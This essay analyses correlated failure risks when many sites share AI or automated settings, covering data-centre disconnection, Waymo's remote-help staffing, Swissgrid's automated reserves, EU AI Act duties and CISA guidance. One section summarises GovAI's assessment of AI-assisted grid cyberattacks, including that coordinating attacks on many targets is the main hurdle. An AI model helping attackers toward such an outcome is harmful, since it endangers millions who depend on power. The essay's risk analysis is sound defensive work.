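A 60 MW data centre is small relative to any large grid. ERCOT estimates that a sudden load loss of more than about 2,600 MW would endanger the Texas system, and one such site is 2.3 per cent of that limit. Forty-three sites could disconnect together and the loss, at 2,580 MW, would still be just below it. But if 60 sites share a setting and the same voltage dip reaches them all, the grid loses 3,600 MW, 38 per cent over the limit. The Eastern Interconnection withstood a slightly larger loss in July 2026, so whether losing those 60 sites is dangerous could depend on the grid.

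Varying the settings across sites changes the odds that they disconnect together. Suppose a certain kind of fault has a one-in-two chance of disconnecting any given site, and that sites with the same design all respond the same way while different designs respond independently.

| Number of designs | Sites per design | Average loss | Chance of losing more than 2,600 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,800 MW | 50% |
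| 4 | 15 | 1,800 MW | 31% |
| 6 | 10 | 1,800 MW | 11% |
| 12 | 5 | 1,800 MW | 7% |
| 60 | 1 | 1,800 MW | 0.02% |

An owner would see the same thing in every row: a 60 MW site that disconnects in half of these faults. Nobody could tell the rows apart without information about the other sites. Even four different designs are not enough, because the chance of exceeding the limit is still nearly one in three.

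Assuming independence is optimistic, because all the sites are reacting to the same fault. Suppose instead that a quarter of them disconnect after three voltage dips in a minute, a quarter after four, a quarter after five and a quarter after six. A fault with four dips then removes 1,800 MW, one with five removes 2,700 MW, and one with six removes all 3,600 MW. Varying the settings makes a large loss rarer but does not reduce the worst case.

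A grid operator could lower the worst case by allowing at most 43 such sites wherever one fault might disconnect them all, or by requiring sites to ride through any sequence of dips that the local breakers can produce.

The same calculation applies to AI agents. In another invented example, a company lets each of 5,000 purchasing agents spend up to $10,000 without approval. If they all run on the same model and one flaw affects them all, the company could lose $50 million, even though the limit on each agent looks prudent. A daily limit on the agents' combined spending would protect the company better than a lower limit on each agent.

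### Taking over by hand

At many sites, people could still run grids and waterworks without AI, as they did before it. Swissgrid's operators had decades of experience in activating reserves when the Optimizer arrived, so they could probably take over again in 2026. In ten years, some operators on shift may never have activated reserves themselves on a difficult day. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The agency also recommends training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as separate sensors.

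An organisation needs enough people with the skills to take over when its AI fails. CAISO's 40 hours of daily review is a full day's work for five people. If Genie did so well that CAISO kept only two of them on the task, and Genie then failed for three days, 72 hours of reviewing would pile up. Several organisations that use the same AI product could also need the same few outside experts at the same time.

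CISA also allows for a return to conventional automation when the AI fails. This is often the better choice because a simple device, such as a float switch on a pump, doesn't need an engineer to be available. CISA suggests setting performance thresholds in advance, so that the return to non-AI systems doesn't depend on somebody noticing a problem and deciding what to do. A realistic drill would switch off the AI without warning on a busy day, at every site that uses it, and measure how far the service falls behind.

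### A long clean record

A record of many small incidents and how each ended is much stronger evidence of safety than the absence of a disaster. As the outage statistics showed, three quiet years rule out only rates above about one large event a year, and many AI deployments are younger than that. CAISO's outage tool was still a pilot at the end of 2025 (Mainzer, 2025, *California ISO 2025 year in review*). Swissgrid's automatic version had been running for about 18 months by December 2026. Even if no serious events occurred in that time, the rate could still be up to two a year.

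Experience also has to match the failure being tested for. Waymo's cars passed thousands of dark signals during the San Francisco blackout, but that is little evidence of how the help desk copes when hundreds of cars request help at once.

A record may look clean because nobody noticed the harm. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set that included this incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity, which is much stronger evidence than the first search provided. If an operator would notice only half of all large events, a given quiet period is consistent with twice the event rate that it would be if the operator noticed them all.

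### Robotaxis that stop and ask for help

For robotaxis such as Waymo's, the claim would be roughly that a car uncertain how to proceed will stop, request help and block a lane for a few minutes at most. This claim draws on several of the six grounds: the car stops, each car is small, and a person can step in. All of them require remote workers to respond quickly, and their response time depends on how many other cars are requesting help.

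The number of workers a fleet needs is the number of cars in the affected area times the requests each car makes per hour times the minutes each request takes, divided by 60. In December 2025, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. If all of them had been there at once, each making two requests an hour that took three minutes to answer, Waymo would have needed 83 workers for that area. Two months later, it had about 70 on duty worldwide. The request rate and the three minutes are guesses, but Waymo has the real figures and could do this calculation for every city it serves.

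Doubling the fleet doubles the number of workers needed. Waymo's new blackout setting reduces that number. If it cut requests to one per car every two hours, 21 workers would be enough. In practice requests bunch together, but these figures assume they arrive evenly, so a careful operator would want much more capacity.

The claim was false for the fleet in December 2025, though it may have been true for nearly every car on nearly every earlier day. Waymo's changes may have made it true for a similar blackout. Waymo could show this by simulating the requests from a whole district, with its usual staff on duty and the city's dispatchers calling the hotline, and publishing the longest wait. It should then repeat the exercise with the mobile network down.

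A claim that outsiders could check would also be more specific. Waymo might say that no car will block a road for more than ten minutes, even if half the cars in a city send requests for help within the same hour. San Francisco could compare that limit with the longest safe delay for an ambulance.

### Data centres that switch to backup power

Whether a data centre can leave the grid at any moment without harm depends on how much other load would leave with it. Tests inside the building can't measure that, but an owner can prove that its own site rides through, say, six voltage dips of a stated depth. The grid operator can then collect the settings of every site, work out which sites would disconnect in each plausible fault, and add up the lost load. This division of work follows the assume-guarantee contracts engineers use for large systems. It would let a grid operator such as PJM or ERCOT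 claim a bounded worst case for a stated list of faults, which a data-centre company could not do.

The calculation also has to include the sites' return to the grid. If 60 sites drawing 60 MW each reconnect at the same moment, demand jumps by 3,600 MW, whereas spreading their return over half an hour limits the rise to 120 MW a minute.

Testing the AI models inside these buildings would reveal nothing about this risk, because no model is involved in the decision to disconnect. A company could test its models very well and still own the equipment that causes a large load loss.

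### Swissgrid's automatic use of reserves

When supply and demand no longer match, Swissgrid has to use control energy, which means paying power stations and other suppliers to change their output or demand at short notice. The Optimizer Autopilot determines how much is needed, selects the cheapest offers and activates them. Steiner, using Swissgrid's own terms, says that the operator "maintains an overview" of the grid and that staff regularly check and categorise the results.

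That is a limited form of supervision. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* justifies the automation on the grounds that real-time complexity "exceeds the human analysis capacity". If operators can't work out the best action in time, they can't fully check the program's choice either. They would probably notice if it made an imbalance obviously worse, but a smaller error that repeated for an hour would be harder to spot.

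Swissgrid also uses manual reserve first and saves automatic reserve for critical situations. If the program activates the wrong amount of manual reserve, the automatic reserve should make up at least part of the difference. The size of the worst case therefore depends on how much the program can get wrong at once, compared with how much automatic reserve is left.

Swissgrid (2026) counts how often it has had to request more than 800 MW of control power. A program that must sometimes activate 800 MW could presumably also do so by mistake, for instance if faulty data made a surplus look like a shortage. After the European grid split in 2021, each half recovered from an imbalance of 5,800 MW, so an 800 MW error alone would be unlikely to cause a continental blackout.

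The state of particular lines could matter more than the total. According to the Swiss energy office, the Swiss coordinator asked Italy for a reduction of only about 300 MW before the Italian blackout of 2003. An error by the program could make a similar difference on a day when the lines across the Alps were close to their limits, but it would do little harm on a quiet day.

Steiner mentions neither a cap on how much the program may activate without approval nor a procedure for when it fails. Swissgrid may well have both, but "maintains an overview" is too vague to support a bound. A cap smaller than the available automatic reserve would support one, as would a replay of past days, including some with heavy cross-border flows, in which engineers give the program reversed readings, hour-old data or no data. They should also test whether anyone notices when the program freezes, since FirstEnergy's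 operators assumed nothing was wrong when their failed software stopped giving alarms.

Swissgrid activated 22 per cent less secondary control energy in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and it partly credits the AI tool. Using less of a reserve leaves more for emergencies, as long as Swissgrid doesn't respond by buying less. The tool may well have made ordinary days safer, even if nobody outside the company knows how bad its worst day could be. Swissgrid plans to automate further tasks, each of which would need its own limit.

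### Forecasts of disaster

Alarming claims should be tested in the same way. The advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted in February that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its example is a model that misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off whole regions.

The mechanism is plausible because grid operators already use automatic disconnection, which a wrong input could trigger. But Gartner gives no probability, no method and no definition of "shut down". If "by 2028" means by the end of that year, misconfigured AI would have to cause such shutdowns about once every four years on average for the forecast to be more likely than not. None of the large blackouts described earlier involved AI. Gartner also doesn't estimate the chance that an AI would have direct control over a large part of the grid, or that the other defences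 would fail or make matters worse, and a bad setting could shut down a country only if both were true.

CybersecAsia reports similar objections from critics, who note that the forecast appeared in a press release and that security vendors' marketing can easily amplify such predictions. They place more weight on poor management of the accounts and permissions that automated systems use. One of them, Darren Guccione, also has a commercial interest, because he runs Keeper Security, which sells software for managing those accounts and permissions.

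Gartner and the critics disagree less than they seem to. If an AI agent with excessive permissions blacked out a country, Gartner could call it misconfigured AI and the critics bad governance. Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed in much the same way about the coding agent Kiro.

Gartner recommends a "kill-switch" that only authorised operators can use. This helps if the grid can run without the AI, but if nothing can replace the controller, switching it off could itself cause an outage. Gartner also recommends testing changes on a full-scale digital copy of the system. The copy would have to include neighbouring systems, because a wrong setting could look harmless in a model that covers only the company's own system.

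*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, examines the possibility of an AI-assisted attack that causes $100 billion in damage. GovAI estimates that this would take a blackout of about 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far. It finds that the main difficulty is organising attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical obstacle. This applies whether the attackers damage equipment or try to start a cascade and keep it going.

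AI companies and governments often choose a level of capability at which they will add costly safeguards. GovAI argues that the ability to cause $100 billion in damage by attacking the grid is a poor threshold. An AI that let unskilled attackers do this would probably already pose worse dangers in other fields. The most capable states may be able to do it without AI, and fear of retaliation holds them back. An attack causing $10 billion in damage looks considerably easier, and GovAI suggests it may be a more useful threshold.

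GovAI's figures imply a cost of about $140 per person per day. At that rate, a blackout affecting 50 million people, as in North America in 2003, would reach $10 billion in about 34 hours. The 2003 blackout was an accident that began with trees touching power lines and a stalled alarm program, so GovAI's estimate of how hard an attack would be doesn't show how likely an accident is. A shared setting can affect many sites at once without the coordination an attacker would need. An accident is less likely to keep 100 million people without power for a week, because nobody would be working to prevent the repairs.

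### What the rules ask developers to assess

The European Union's AI Act classes AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms the new date. For high-risk AI that is built into regulated products or serves as their safety component, the law firm VdA gives a starting date of 2 August 2028.

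As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The developer must make the system as resilient as possible to faults in its environment, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. Once the system is in use, the developer must monitor its interaction with other AI systems where relevant.

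These duties extend beyond the system itself, but Article 9 limits the risk assessment to risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. It does not clearly require a developer to estimate what would happen if a competitor's systems failed at the same time. Sixty developers could each write a sound assessment of one small system without any of them assessing the combined risk.

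The Act would also not cover much of what went wrong in the cases above. A battery system that follows a fixed voltage threshold is not AI in the Act's sense, so a mass disconnection of data centres falls outside the high-risk rules. Robotaxis in Europe come mainly under separate vehicle-approval laws. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks" at EU level, but that term covers large-scale harm from the models themselves and doesn't refer specifically to coupled infrastructure.

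CISA's guidance is voluntary and mainly for companies that run infrastructure. Its recommendations on coupling go further than the Act's requirements for developers. It lists a higher risk of cascading failure from "tighter coupling of actions" as a possible effect of unreliable AI. Under the guidance, operators should inventory their AI components and everything that relies on them. They should also update their safety procedures to cover the new ways the whole system can fail and how to bypass or replace the AI.

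CISA advises against letting AI actively run equipment without a person involved, and says large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. It also acknowledges that problems with an active controller can escalate before operators notice them, so a person's presence is not enough. CISA wants operators to ask whether a product can work without a constant internet connection, and to have the supplier tell them if it finds that its AI can give improper advice.

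Thapa and colleagues recommend what they call bounded deployment, in which designers restrict an AI system's authority, its connections and how far its effects can reach. They also propose judging systems by the time between detecting a problem and containing it. An operator can compare that time with how soon a failure could spread outside the system.

The AI Act and CISA's guidance both leave it to others to add up worst cases across companies. NERC began assigning that job to grid planners for data centres in North America in its May 2026 alert. Neither the Act nor CISA's guidance assigns it to anyone for robotaxi fleets, or for AI controllers that several utilities buy from the same supplier.
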